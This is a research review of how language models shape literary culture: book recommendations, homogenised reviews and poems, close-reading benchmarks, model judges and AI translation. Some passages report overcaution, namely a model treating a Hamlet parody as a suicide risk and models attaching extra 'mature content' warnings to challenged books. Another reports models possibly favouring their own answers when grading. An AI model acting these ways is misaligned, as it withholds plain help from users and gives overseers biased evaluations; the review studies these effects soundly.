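GPT-4's recommendations were slightly less popular than those of the filter RP3β for books and films, and much less popular for music. This counts against the idea that a chatbot simply repeats the best-seller list. But GPT-4's book recommendations had lower aggregate diversity, covering fewer than half of the available titles, compared with 85% for RP3β and 96% for another filter, ItemKNN.

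GPT-4 also had the highest novelty score for books. The score gives credit only for recommendations that match a person's real choices, so random selection scored close to zero even though it used almost the whole catalogue. GPT-4's novelty score was 1.9 times that of the best conventional system, which matches books by genre and author, but the share of its recommendations that people had chosen was also 1.8 times as high. Most of its lead in novelty therefore came from matching people's choices more often, not from recommending more obscure books.

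Some of that accuracy may come from memorization. Di Palma and colleagues warn that models may have seen the test data during training, and cite research finding that GPT-4 had memorized about 81% of a MovieLens dataset. Memorization can't explain all of it, however, since GPT-4 did relatively badly on films.

GPT-4's advantage was clearest for people who had made ten choices or fewer. For them, it was more accurate than RP3β at recommending books, music and films. A collaborative filter has little data on a new reader, but a language model can draw on what people have written about the few books the reader mentions. Even for this group, GPT-4 recommended fewer different books than RP3β, 597 compared with 1,044.

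The test also left out the most obscure works, because Di Palma and colleagues kept only items that at least ten people had chosen and excluded suggestions that were not in the catalogue. GPT-4 may have suggested good novels that few Facebook users had listed, but the test would not have counted them.

The two audits are compatible because they gave the models different information. Toro Isaza and Kopp told the models nothing about the reader, so each model recommended its default canon. Di Palma and colleagues supplied a history, so the answers differed from person to person. A reader who asks a chatbot for "some good novels" should expect Jane Austen, but will probably get something more personal by listing ten favourites.

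### Newer models, other languages and web search

Companies have since replaced the models in both audits, but newer research on related tasks suggests that some of the same tendencies remain. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found that popularity bias persists when language models act as recommenders. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) compared the news stories that a model recommended with those that readers opened next. The readers opened 101,026 different stories, but the model recommended only 20,689. An index of concentration rose only from 0.900 to 0.907, so the index alone would not have shown most of this loss of variety.

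Prestige can also influence newer models. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It varied only details such as the journal and the authors' university, keeping the content of the academic papers the same. This changed 39.2% of the recommendations, usually in favour of the more prestigious version, and the journal mattered most. The leading commercial models were less susceptible than small open ones. If novels work the same way, a well-known publisher's name could make a chatbot more likely to recommend a book, much as it already influences human critics.

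A survey of values provides some indirect evidence that Chinese models do not have a different canon from Western ones. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that models from the United States, Europe and China, along with a Saudi–Chinese one, all gave answers close to those of Western populations. These included three Chinese models in the Qwen family, despite their heavy training on Chinese text. But the paper attributes the result less to the training data than to the test, which consisted of ten questions in English. A Chinese model that gives Western answers to an English survey might still recommend *Dream of the Red Chamber* to someone who asks in Chinese.

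Training a model in another language may not be enough to change its cultural references. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes an earlier test called CAMeL, in which 16 models had to fill in names, foods and other items in sentences with an Arab setting. The models, even those trained only on Arabic, systematically favoured Western items.

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models answered questions about countries more accurately in English, German, Spanish and Russian than in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. A reader who asks in Hindi for book recommendations may therefore get a less accurate list, even if it includes more Indian books. An audit of book recommendations would have to check both which authors are listed and whether the titles are real.

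Web search could reduce a model's dependence on what it learned in training. Reedsy, a company that sells services to authors, says ChatGPT looks up candidate books on Amazon and Goodreads to confirm that they exist and fit the request. If so, ChatGPT may pass over a book with little information online and recommend one with more. Reedsy has a commercial interest in advising authors on this, so its claim is best treated as a lead for researchers to follow up.

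A test on Goodreads data suggests that letting a language model look up information improves its book recommendations but doesn't remove the advantage of popular books. *RRCM* (2026) describes a recommender in which a language model decides when to look up a book's description or other readers' histories. It gave better results than two earlier systems for popular, moderately popular and obscure books, but the gap between popular and obscure books remained. Its training rewarded good rankings but not balance between popular and obscure books. A search tool with a different goal could, for example, look first in the catalogues of small presses.

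### Whether the prompt or the persona changes who is named

A larger audit, of scholars instead of books, shows which parts of a prompt affect recommendations. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent 928,800 requests to recommend scholars to 43 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Chinese models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Yi. The prompts varied the field, the scholars' seniority and the number of names requested. They also gave the model a persona, such as a doctoral student in Ecuador looking for a supervisor.

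They then estimated that the persona's location accounted for 31% of the variation in the recommended scholars' geographic diversity and 24% of the variation in their ethnic diversity. The choice of model accounted for only about 2% of each. The language of the prompt and the persona's role had almost no effect. A persona in Japan received the least varied list, made up of especially prominent scholars.

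Some of the effect of location may be reasonable. A student in Japan might well want a supervisor nearby, and the models did name more scholars who worked there. The audit used only English, Spanish and German, languages in which models tend to answer well, so the small effect of language may not extend to Hindi or Chinese.

Prompts had little influence on popularity bias. All the factors together, including the choice of model, explained 15% of the variation in how often the models named scholars with many publications, and 12% for scholars with many citations. More capable models gave more accurate answers but did not name a more representative set of scholars. For books, this suggests that a reader who mentions living in Lagos may get recommendations for different authors, but not necessarily less famous ones.

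*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google picked posts from social media. Asking for "informative" or "engaging" posts greatly changed the tone and style of the selection, but changed the mix of authors much less. The models saw only the text of each post, so the researchers infer that the mix depends on associations between what people write about and who they are. By the same logic, hiding authors' names from a model that screens manuscripts would not guarantee a balanced selection.

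Personal details in a prompt can also lead to stereotyped recommendations. For *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Das and Sakib (2024) asked models to recommend books, films and songs for invented people, such as a 40-year-old female chef. Of the biographies that GPT suggested to comedians and writers, 92% went to the comedians. When the prompts also described the person's background, personality and home, the comedians' share fell to 79%. People from rich families got more fantasy novels, and people from poor families got more biographies.

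Das and Sakib tried two remedies. In the first, they added a sentence to the prompt requesting recommendations inclusive of various groups. In the second, they had the model look up suitable titles in a list of 200 books, 200 films and 200 songs before it answered. In the examples they report, both remedies made the mix of genres more similar for different people. GPT had drawn up the list and also sorted the recommendations into genres, so its biases could have affected both the second remedy and the measurement. They also did not count authors, so a list with a balanced mix of genres could still be almost entirely by Americans.

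If a remedy gives everyone recommendations from the same 200 books, it treats the chef and the comedian more equally, but it may also make their reading more alike. A better remedy would stop the model from guessing a reader's taste from sex or income while still letting it respond to the books the reader mentions.

In the audit of academic papers, telling models to ignore prestige reduced their mentions of prestigious journals faster than it reduced their preference for them. A mild instruction of this kind backfired with the leading commercial models. Readers who want less famous books may do better to name a country, a period or a type of publisher than to ask for "diverse" ones, since specifying a location changed the scholars' names but the word "global" hardly changed the canon. None of the studies discussed here directly compared the two approaches for novels.

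### Library questions and challenged books

Libraries have a professional duty to serve everyone equally, so a model that answers readers' questions there must not treat some of them worse. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) tested this with three small open models from 2024 that a library could run on its own computers. It extended *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025), a study of university libraries, to public libraries. The researchers wrote emails to an imaginary librarian and signed them with names typical of different sexes and ethnic groups. They collected 15,000 answers and trained software to guess the sender's group from the wording of the answer. If the software did no better than chance, it had found no difference between the answers to different groups.

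Predictions of a user's race or ethnicity from the models' answers were no better than chance for any model. Predictions of sex were slightly better than chance for one model, Llama 3.1, and only in the university setting. The difference was in the greeting, as the model began with "Dear" and the person's name in 66% of its answers to women and 48% of its answers to men. By comparison, a 2006 audit of human librarians, which Wang and colleagues cite, found less complete and less courteous replies to people with African American or Arab-sounding names.

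This result is reassuring about courtesy but is very weak evidence about book recommendations. The software analyzed only the 50 most common content words in the answers, so it would miss most differences in the titles suggested. The questions for public libraries were about scanning forms, uploading a CV and recovering a password, and none asked for something to read.

Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, tested whether cautious models refuse to discuss books that people have tried to remove from libraries, and found that they almost never do. They chose 200 books that had faced formal challenges in US schools or libraries, and 200 others of similar periods and genres with no recorded challenge. In February 2026 they put 17 questions about each book to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and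 the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers were refusals.

The models did add more warnings to their answers about challenged books. Phrases such as "mature content" appeared in 44.6% of these answers, compared with 33.3% for the other books. The gap was smallest for Claude, at 8.4 percentage points, and largest for Gemini, at 15.3. It also depended on the question, rising from 5.8 points when a user asked whether a book was a good read to 13.5 points when a parent asked whether a 14-year-old should be allowed to read it.

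The largest gap, 19 points, came from a request for a library catalogue note on why a book had been challenged. Part of this gap comes from the request itself, which invites a list of objections to the challenged books and makes little sense for the others.

Yu and colleagues also argue that models exaggerate the link between challenged books and sex. They estimate that about 65% of the challenged books and 5% of the others contain sexual content, while the models mentioned it in 87.5% of answers about challenged books and 44.5% of answers about the others. But the gap between the two groups was smaller in the answers (43 points) than in the books (about 60 points). The models mentioned sex too often for both groups, and the excess was proportionally much larger for the unchallenged books. The researchers counted mentions with a keyword search, which could also pick up a sentence saying that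 a book has no sexual content.

A warning can affect whether a teacher or parent chooses a book, even when the model describes the book fairly. The more serious possibility is that a model never suggests the book, which a test that supplies the titles can't detect. Fame seems to make some challenged books less likely to be left out. *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *1984*, both in the sample of challenged books, are among the four titles that the models in Toro Isaza and Kopp's study named most often. Less famous challenged books, such as Maia Kobabe's graphic memoir *Gender Queer*, don't have that advantage.

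## Tests of how language models summarize, interpret and judge works

Someone who has chosen a novel may still ask a chatbot what the book is about, what it means or whether it is good. The answers serve some of the same purposes as jacket copy, criticism and teaching. If they hardly vary, people could read many different books and still share much the same view of each one.

### Generative monoculture in book reviews

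*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) introduced the term "generative monoculture" for cases where a model's output varies less than the human text it learned from. Researchers test for it by comparing how much a feature, such as whether a book review is favourable, varies in human and generated text. One measure of this variation is entropy, which is 0.67 if six out of ten human reviews of a novel are favourable and 0 if all ten of a model's reviews are.

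The original test covered 742 books, with ten reviews of each from the website Goodreads. Five models wrote up to ten reviews per book from the title alone, and software labelled each review positive or negative. The table shows the share of books that got only positive reviews.

| Reviewer | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, before tuning | 5.9% |
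| Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 trained on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 chat, tuned on human preferences | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Before tuning, Llama 2 came close to the human figure, so most of the narrowing seems to happen when developers turn a raw model into a helpful assistant. The generated reviews also covered fewer topics per book. Topics with keywords such as "rob" and "kill" came up much less often than in readers' reviews.

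Simple remedies did not help much. Prompting for a review in the voice of a particular person reduced the share of books with only positive reviews to 58.1% for Llama 2 chat, but only to 97.6% for GPT-4. At a temperature of 1.5, with no limit on unlikely words, only about half of Llama 2 chat's reviews were usable.

The test has weaknesses. Its yes-or-no label does not distinguish mild approval from strong enthusiasm, and a title alone gives a model little to criticize. Wu and colleagues also had to assume that the models had trained on Goodreads reviews. Companies have since replaced all of these models. Still, the gap between 2.8% and 100% is too large to come from labelling errors alone, and such reviews would have told readers little about why people dislike a novel.

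Less variety is sometimes an improvement. In the same study, models' solutions to programming problems were more alike than people's, but also more than twice as likely to be correct. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that researchers should decide for each task what kind of variety is useful. A model should give everyone the same answer about who wrote *Beloved*, but its interpretations of the novel's ghost should vary.

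### Which topics gain and lose prominence

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) introduces a way to identify which views have disappeared, which a fall in entropy doesn't show. The researchers tested it by asking models for solutions to climate change, comparing eight families of open models before and after tuning. Each model answered each of 64 versions of the question 50 times, and the researchers sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics.

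Tuning made renewable energy far more prominent, and made social and political change and alternative economic systems less prominent. In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, tuning similarly made universal basic income and retraining more prominent and reforms of renting and pensions less prominent.

Peter and colleagues write that renewable energy is almost 50 times more likely to appear after tuning, but their figure, 44.7, is a ratio of odds. If an untuned model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of answers, multiplying the odds by 44.7 would raise that to 83%, or about eight times as often. The example prompts also call for a one-sentence answer, which leaves little room for more than one idea.

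The direction of the change can differ between generations of models. Tuning made nuclear power appear less often in the output of the open models, but it appeared much more often in the output of newer commercial models, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku. Alternative economic systems stayed rare in both.

The study did not include books, but its method would suit them. Researchers could ask tuned and untuned models what a novel is about and count how often each mentions love, class, religion or empire. This would show what tuning changes, but to find out what is missing compared with human criticism, they would also need a sample of that criticism, as in the test on Goodreads.

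### Why AI poems rhyme

In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) tested whether models also reduce the variety of literary form. Nine models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, wrote 15,018 poems. Software counted a poem as rhyming if at least 40% of its lines had an exact rhyme, a rule that agreed well with human labels on older poems. Heuser compared the results with those for 1,000 published poems per half-century, by poets born between 1600 and 2000.

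For about three centuries, 84 to 91% of the published poems rhymed. The share fell to 70% in the late nineteenth century, 14% in the early twentieth and 4% among postwar poets. When the prompt did not mention rhyme, 95% of the models' poems rhymed. When the prompt asked for unrhymed verse, 53% still rhymed, ranging from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro.

The models rhymed more than poets of any period, but they led those of the most traditional periods by only a few percentage points. Some of the neutral prompts also asked for four-line stanzas or groups of two lines, forms that traditionally rhyme. The gap between the models' 95% and postwar poets' 4% is much stronger evidence, because neither the prompts nor the software's errors could explain it.

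Heuser argues that the training text can't explain the models' habit of rhyming, because the published poems that were probably in it did not rhyme more than the others. But this comparison covers only poems from literary collections, not song lyrics, greeting cards or amateur verse, and it doesn't account for how many copies of each poem are online.

The evidence about tuning is more convincing. Heuser gave tuned and untuned versions of Llama 3.1 the first five lines of published poems and had them write the rest. When the poems were by postwar poets, the tuned version rhymed about 60% of the time and the untuned one about 10%. The untuned model had evidently learned that recent poems seldom rhyme, and tuning largely overrode this.

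Tuned models write rhyming poems by default. Many people also expect poems to rhyme, and someone who wants a verse for a birthday card may be happy with the result. But a teenager who knows poetry mainly from chatbots could get a badly outdated impression of what poets do. This default doesn't show that models would rate a free-verse poem lower, since writing and judging are different tasks.

Heuser also asked models to reconstruct lost records of authors published by Random House between 1950 and 2000, with each author's race. About half of the authors they listed were white, compared with 90 to 95% in reality. In similar lists of novelists since 1800, most models made 90 to 100% of the authors women, while the true share was 40 to 50%. Heuser sees the same tendency to idealize in both the rhymes and the lists. But the Random House lists are more varied than the real ones, so they are not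 an example of generative monoculture. Models can thus make past publishing look far more open than it was, even though the reading lists they recommended in Toro Isaza and Kopp's audit were mostly American and British.

### Simulated audiences

A publisher or concert promoter might want to use a model as a stand-in for an audience. Research companies such as Qualtrics have begun to offer panels of simulated respondents, according to *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well such respondents reproduce real people's taste in music.

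Ma and colleagues started from a 2012 US survey in which 9,249 people said which of 17 genres they liked. They told three models each person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education and income, and whether the person lived in a city, then had the models answer the same questions. GPT-4.1 answered 30 times for each person, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered 15 times each, for a total of 554,940 simulated respondents.

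The real respondents liked about four genres on average and the simulated ones about seven or eight. The error varied greatly by genre. The table shows four genres that were almost equally popular in the real survey.

| Genre | Real respondents | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop | 19% | 18% | 24% | 19% |
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 45% | 61% |
| Bluegrass | 19% | 71% | 60% | 64% |
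| Latin or salsa | 18% | 12% | 11% | 10% |

GPT-4.1 estimated that folk had more than six times as many fans as Latin music, although the two had almost the same number. The only genres that all three models underestimated were Latin music, reggae, and a combined category for Asian, African and Middle Eastern music.

Most of the real links between tastes were also missing among the simulated respondents. Real people who liked blues were much more likely to like classic rock, but there was almost no such link among the simulated ones. The link between hip-hop and bluegrass, by contrast, rose from 0.07 among real people to 0.61 among simulated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues read this as an invented connection between the two genres. But their measure doesn't distinguish positive links from negative ones, so the result may just as well mean that simulated fans of one genre rarely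 liked the other.

The results for race make that second reading more likely. With other characteristics held constant, white people in the real survey were 12 percentage points more likely than others to like bluegrass, but in the simulation the gap was about 50 points. Women were 11 points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals in the survey and 56 points more likely in the simulation. Women in the survey were also slightly more likely to like country music, which doesn't fit the stereotype, and this difference almost disappeared in the simulation. Income was barely related to liking classical music in the survey, but the models linked the two.

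The models were slightly less accurate for white, richer and better-educated people, even though these groups write more of the text on the internet. Ma and colleagues suggest two causes. Tuning may reward agreeable answers, and online text may repeat claims such as "opera is for the elite" more often than it records what people play at home.

The models date from 2025 and worked from only a few facts about each person. The shoppers in the RecLoop simulation had profiles based on real purchases, which may make them more lifelike. Even so, a simulated audience of this kind is a poor basis for deciding what to publish. A company could correct the figures for folk music with a real survey, but then it would hardly need the simulation. Publishers would most like help with unusual first novels, but there is no data for correcting the figures for those.

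### What close-reading tests measure

*KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on close reading, the detailed analysis of how a text's language creates its meaning. It uses 1,331 multiple-choice questions based on 49 essays from a university literature course. Some questions were about the purpose of a metaphor, others about the historical context that best explained it. The right answers came from essays with good grades, and an AI model wrote most of the wrong ones.

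Sui and colleagues report that models trailed experienced readers on 10 of the 11 types of question. That comparison is between the best model on each type and the best of only three human readers. On average, the readers scored 65.6%, while the best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 69.7%. The readers' scores on individual types ranged from 0 to 100%, which suggests that each reader answered only a few questions of some types. The test therefore gives little support to the claim that people did better.

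*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) used open-ended questions and newer models. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions with ideal answers, and six of these scholars graded the answers of 17 models. Claude Fable 5 got 72% of the available marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60%. These three commercial models earned full marks on 73% of the skills tested in questions about logic, but only 53% of those tested in questions about texts.

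One question presented Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot and asked how the change of style affected it. All 17 models scored zero. In a reworded version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes treated the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice.

Foster and colleagues found that models often gave a familiar interpretation without checking it against the text. They also tended to give only one meaning when the text allowed two. In one dialogue, a speaker promises a long backstory and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." DeepSeek R1 interpreted this as a request to leave the story out, and Gemini as a request to tell it. The ideal answer gives both meanings. Each model was overconfident in its interpretation, but someone who asked both models would have seen both.

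Tuning had a different effect here than in the reviews and poems. It raised DeepSeek V3's score from 3% to 41%, and that of a smaller model from the French company Mistral from 3% to 35%. The untuned models could barely do the task, though the shorter limits on their answers may explain part of the gap. Going back to untuned models would therefore restore some variety but lose most of the useful criticism.

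### Whether models favour some ways of reading

None of these results shows whether models prefer formalist criticism to, for example, feminist or postcolonial criticism. Both close-reading tests reward a particular kind of answer. The questions in Sui and colleagues' test come from one course that taught one method. Only two of the eleven people who wrote questions for Foster and colleagues' test were literary scholars. In that test, a model had to make the points that the question's author considered necessary. A good postcolonial reading could score badly on either test. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) cautions that its results may not apply outside the English-language canon.

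There is little direct evidence on whether language models repeatedly favour familiar or dominant readings. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) still describes this as an open question. It cites an experiment in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, but that experiment concerned people's writing, not their interpretations. In Foster and colleagues' test, models tended to give familiar interpretations, which also suggests such a bias, though many of the questions contained deliberate traps.

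Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment on several dozen works from different countries. Some would be famous works with a long record of criticism, and others would be unpublished, so that no model could repeat what critics had already written. Two studies have shown that using unpublished works is practical. In *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2023), GPT-4 interpreted eight poems that were still unpublished when its training ended, and a critic who did not know that AI was involved assessed the readings. For *Poller* (2026), five poets supplied 40 unpublished Chinese poems, and both people and models evaluated GPT-4's readings of them.

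Several models would then answer an open question such as "What is this novel about?" many times and in several languages. Scholars would classify the approaches in these answers and in human criticism of the same works, without knowing which texts came from AI. Suppose the critics' readings of a novel are 40% formalist, 30% historical, 20% postcolonial and 10% feminist, while a model's are 80%, 15%, 5% and 0%. Entropy, which measures how varied the readings are, would be 1.28 for the critics and 0.61 for the model. This drop would be generative monoculture in interpretation. The result would depend on which human criticism serves as the baseline, since academic journals, newspapers and Goodreads reviews differ in their approaches.

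The researchers would also have to distinguish variety within each answer from variety between answers. A chatbot that described the same four approaches to a book to everyone would offer each reader more variety than most newspaper reviews do, but all readers would learn the same things about the book.

Counting approaches also does not measure the quality of the readings. Hershcovich and colleagues propose that scholars judge separately whether a reading contains errors, how well the evidence supports it and how plausible they find it. In their example, a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen likens an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". One critic may read this as a hint of her approaching death and another as a gentle joke, and each can recognize that the other's reading is defensible. Researchers could use such judgements to test whether the postcolonial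 readings a model gives on request are as well supported as its formalist ones.

### How AI readings affect readers

In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 400 US adults to interpret three poems with no help, with one interpretation by GPT-4o, or with three AI interpretations. Two graders with degrees in English scored what the participants wrote.

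Seeing one AI interpretation of a poem raised the quality of people's own interpretations by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. It also increased their enjoyment of the poems, mainly among people who had never taken a university course in the humanities. Seeing three AI interpretations raised quality by 0.59 points but did not increase enjoyment, and it lowered the confidence of people who had taken such a course. One participant described the AI as a threat and avoided reading the other answers.

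Some of the gain in quality may come from copying, because people whose answers closely resembled the AI's had scores closer to the AI's. These people also enjoyed the poems less. About half of the participants said they had not used the AI, although a reading was on their screen.

People who were offered three readings in this experiment looked only at the first in 42% of cases and at all three in 46%. A service that tries to prevent narrow interpretation by offering alternatives behind a button would therefore leave many readers with whichever interpretation it shows first. The experiment mainly measured quality and pleasure, so its main results don't show whether the participants' own readings grew more alike. That would be a natural question to test next, because everyone in the group with one reading saw the same text.

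### Summaries and book descriptions

Even a short summary interprets a work, because it leaves most of the work out. Hershcovich and colleagues cite a study of AI summaries of nineteenth-century Scandinavian novels, in which automatic grading was less reliable for factual accuracy and details of the setting. A company that checks its summaries only with another model could miss errors in either.

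A summary can be accurate and still give a poor idea of a book. Publishers Weekly's review of the linguist Naomi Baron's book *Reader Bot* quotes her remark that an AI summary of *Beloved* can feel like a company's earnings report. This is an opinion about the experience of reading, so checking the summary's facts would not settle it.

AI descriptions of books could also give some literary traditions more prestige than others. Mengyuan Zhou, a translation researcher in Hong Kong, designed a pilot study of this, *Literary Canons and Algorithmic Framing*, which compares AI descriptions of 20 contemporary novels. Some are by writers who have won the Nobel Prize since 2000, and the others come from the Global South and have won major national or regional prizes. The study would test whether the descriptions make the first group sound universal and timeless and the second sound local. Some prompts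 give the model only basic data about the book, and others resemble those of a commercial platform. The conference abstract describes the design but reports no results.

The design could detect a difference, but the cause would be hard to identify. Several recent Nobel laureates, such as Abdulrazak Gurnah and Mo Yan, were born in the Global South, so prestige and region overlap. Stressing Lagos may also be appropriate if the novel is about Lagos. Comparing the model's description with the publisher's jacket copy would help show whether the model adds a local emphasis or repeats the publisher's.

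### Models as judges

Foster and colleagues also tested models as graders. GPT-5.6 Sol marked answers to reworded versions of the questions, using the same ideal answers as the human experts. Sol and the experts agreed on which model was better in 132 of 136 pairs. However, each comparison uses averages over 222 questions, and averages hide many individual errors. On single questions, Sol's average mark differed from the human mark by at least one point out of two in 21% of cases. Some of that gap arises because Sol and the experts marked different answers.

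Qwen3 14B, a small Chinese model, was a weaker judge than Sol and made worse mistakes. One question concerned a joke in which "number" could mean a telephone number or a colourful shirt. One model explained the joke by referring to a song about a gardener, which the dialogue never mentions. Qwen gave this explanation full marks, while Sol gave it none. Qwen also ranked that model second out of 17, while Sol and the experts ranked it eleventh.

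These judges had an ideal answer for comparison, which an editor reading a new novel lacks. Prize juries and publishers also have to judge individual works, where the automated scores were least reliable. Agreement on an overall ranking is therefore weak support for letting a model choose between two manuscripts.

Jain and colleagues asked 22 people whether pairs of answers differed in a meaningful way. People agreed less often about creative writing than about any other kind of task. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the majority's view of creative writing fairly well, with a correlation of 0.87. GPT-4o (0.74) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.67) did worse than a standard measure of similarity that needs no judge (0.79). But there were only 15 pairs of creative texts, and the people and models judged whether the texts differed, not which was better.

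Models may also favour text written by AI, especially their own. Foster and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred answers from their own model families, even after the researchers controlled for human ratings of quality. In Foster and colleagues' own test, the experts placed Gemini second and Sol third, while Sol placed itself second and Gemini third. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the two sets of answers differed. However, the records given to Sol included the models' names, which the human graders could also see.

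These preferences concern answers to questions and may not extend to fiction and poetry. The ChatGPT-based critic that rated an imitation of *Paradise Lost* as highly as a poem by Emily Dickinson is a single informal case. A proper test would give editors and models the same unlabelled stories, some by people and some by AI, and check whether the models rated the AI stories higher than the editors did. The AI stories should come from several models, because a model that favours only its own prose would do less damage in a mixed jury than one that favours all AI prose over human work.

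## Translation markets: which books cross languages

A critic or chatbot can recommend a Bengali novel, but most people can't read it until someone translates it. Publishers have usually decided which books to translate, and they have turned most down because of the expense. Software can now translate a whole novel for $100 or less. That could open the market to neglected literatures or add more books from the languages that already dominate.

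### The order of languages before AI

The sociologist Johan Heilbron describes translation as a world system with a centre and a periphery. A language is central if publishers elsewhere translate many books from it, however many people speak it. About 60% of the world's book translations since 2000 came from English, up from 43% in 1979. German and French supplied about 10% each, Russian, Spanish, Italian and Swedish 1 to 3% each, and every other language, including Chinese and Arabic, less than 1%. The number of translations has grown since 1980, but they come from fewer languages.

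The most central languages are also the hardest to enter. Publishers translate proportionately fewer books into English than into German or French, and fewer into those than into Swedish or Greek. A book that appears in English has a better chance of reaching other languages, because publishers in smaller markets often follow the choices of larger ones.

*Books in Translation*, by Kovač, Wischenbart and colleagues, updated this picture for Europe in April 2026. It responded to the end of UNESCO's Index Translationum, the database behind the older worldwide figures. According to Publishers Weekly, the report found that 50 to 70% of translated titles across most of the continent come from English. Translations typically make up 20 to 40% of book production in markets with fewer than 10 million speakers, and about 12 to 15% of new books in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Multiplying these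 ranges suggests that translations from English make up roughly 6 to 11% of new books in a large country and 10 to 28% in a small one. Most new books are therefore still originally written in the local language. But these percentages count titles, so a best-selling thriller counts as much as a poetry collection with 300 buyers.

*The ThinkPub Report "Books in Translation"* (2026), a press release from Rüdiger Wischenbart Content and Consulting, reports that the share of English is growing and attributes this to global market power and the rising cost of translation rights.

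Direct translations between small languages such as Slovenian and Bulgarian are "almost non-existent". Translators often work from an English version instead, using English as a pivot language. Translating twice adds a second round of changes to the text. Relying on English editions also limits the choice of books, because a publisher in Sofia who does so can pick only from the Slovenian books that an English-language publisher has already accepted.

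Japanese comics show that the ranking of the most translated languages can change without AI. In France, Japanese was the second most translated language in 2024, with 19.9% of translated titles. In Germany, manga overtook translations from French in 2021 and made up 12.8% of new translated titles in 2023. Japanese also passed French in Poland, with 11%. Heilbron's list of central and semi-central languages doesn't include Japanese. However, a manga series can run to dozens of volumes that each count as a title, so the number of Japanese authors in translation has probably grown less than these percentages suggest. Demand for manga also doesn't necessarily increase demand for other Japanese writing, such as poetry.

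### Who selects and funds translations into English

PEN America, a writers' organization, interviewed 17 translators and 20 editors for *Fairness in Publishing*, its report on literary translation in the United States. A project can begin when a publisher approaches a translator, an agent finds a book, or a translator pitches one, but an editor at a publishing house always has to accept it.

Most of these editors work at small presses. According to a 2019 analysis cited by PEN America, independent and nonprofit publishers brought out 86% of translated works. The five largest companies brought out only 14%, although they control an estimated 80% or more of the US book market. Translations are commonly estimated to make up about 3% of all books published in the US, but that figure comes from data collected in the 2000s.

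Which books reach an editor depends on who has agents. One editor told PEN America that a French or German submission arrived every day, while writing from South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabic-speaking world took a lot of research to find.

Grants from foreign governments also influence which books publishers translate. All the publishers PEN America interviewed said grants played a role in their work. A grant is usually $5,000 to $15,000 per book. Translators in a 2022 survey earned an average of 13 cents a word, or $10,400 for an 80,000-word novel, so a grant can cover much or all of the translator's fee. Norway's literature agency awarded 529 translation grants in 2024. By contrast, one independent press found no support for Arabic literature and lost thousands of dollars on an Arabic book it published in 2018. Its publisher would do it again, but said the press could not afford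 many such losses.

Slovenia publishes 3,800 original works a year and supported the translation of 165 titles between 2020 and 2024. Bulgaria publishes nearly twice as many books but supported the translation of only 18. Kovač and colleagues conclude that public money is decisive in keeping a variety of languages in the market.

Money also helps authors find an audience abroad. In Heilbron's account, nearly all internationally known Dutch writers started with readings at embassies, cultural institutes and university departments of Dutch. Some then won over foreign editors and critics, and a few of those became famous worldwide. South Korea's translation institute reportedly spent about $720,000 on translations of Han Kang's work and on her appearances at literary events before she won the 2024 Nobel Prize. Writers from poorer countries rarely get such help, and a cheap translation would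 not make up for the lack of it.

### How AI changes the costs

The British start-up GlobeScribe charges $100 to translate a novel, Publishers Weekly reports, and its Indian competitor Ailaysa charges about $1 per thousand words, or about $80 for the 80,000-word novel above. Amazon says Kindle Translate, its service for self-published authors, is free during its trial phase.

Publishers still have to pay for rights, editing, printing and promotion. Ailaysa's co-founder, Senthil Nathan, says that even 99% accuracy is not enough for a book, because 300 pages would contain about 900 wrong words. If an editor corrected the example novel for half a translator's usual rate, the text would cost $5,280 instead of $10,400. That saving may not be enough to make a book viable if its publisher expects to sell 500 copies. Editors who can check a translation against the original are also likely hardest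 to find for the languages that publishers translate least.

AI translation most helps authors and publishers who could never have paid a translator, such as a self-published romance novelist or a small press with a long list of older titles. Readers benefit if they get books that would otherwise not exist in their language, but translators lose work. In a 2024 survey by the UK's Society of Authors, cited by PEN America, more than a third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and more than 40% said it had reduced their income.

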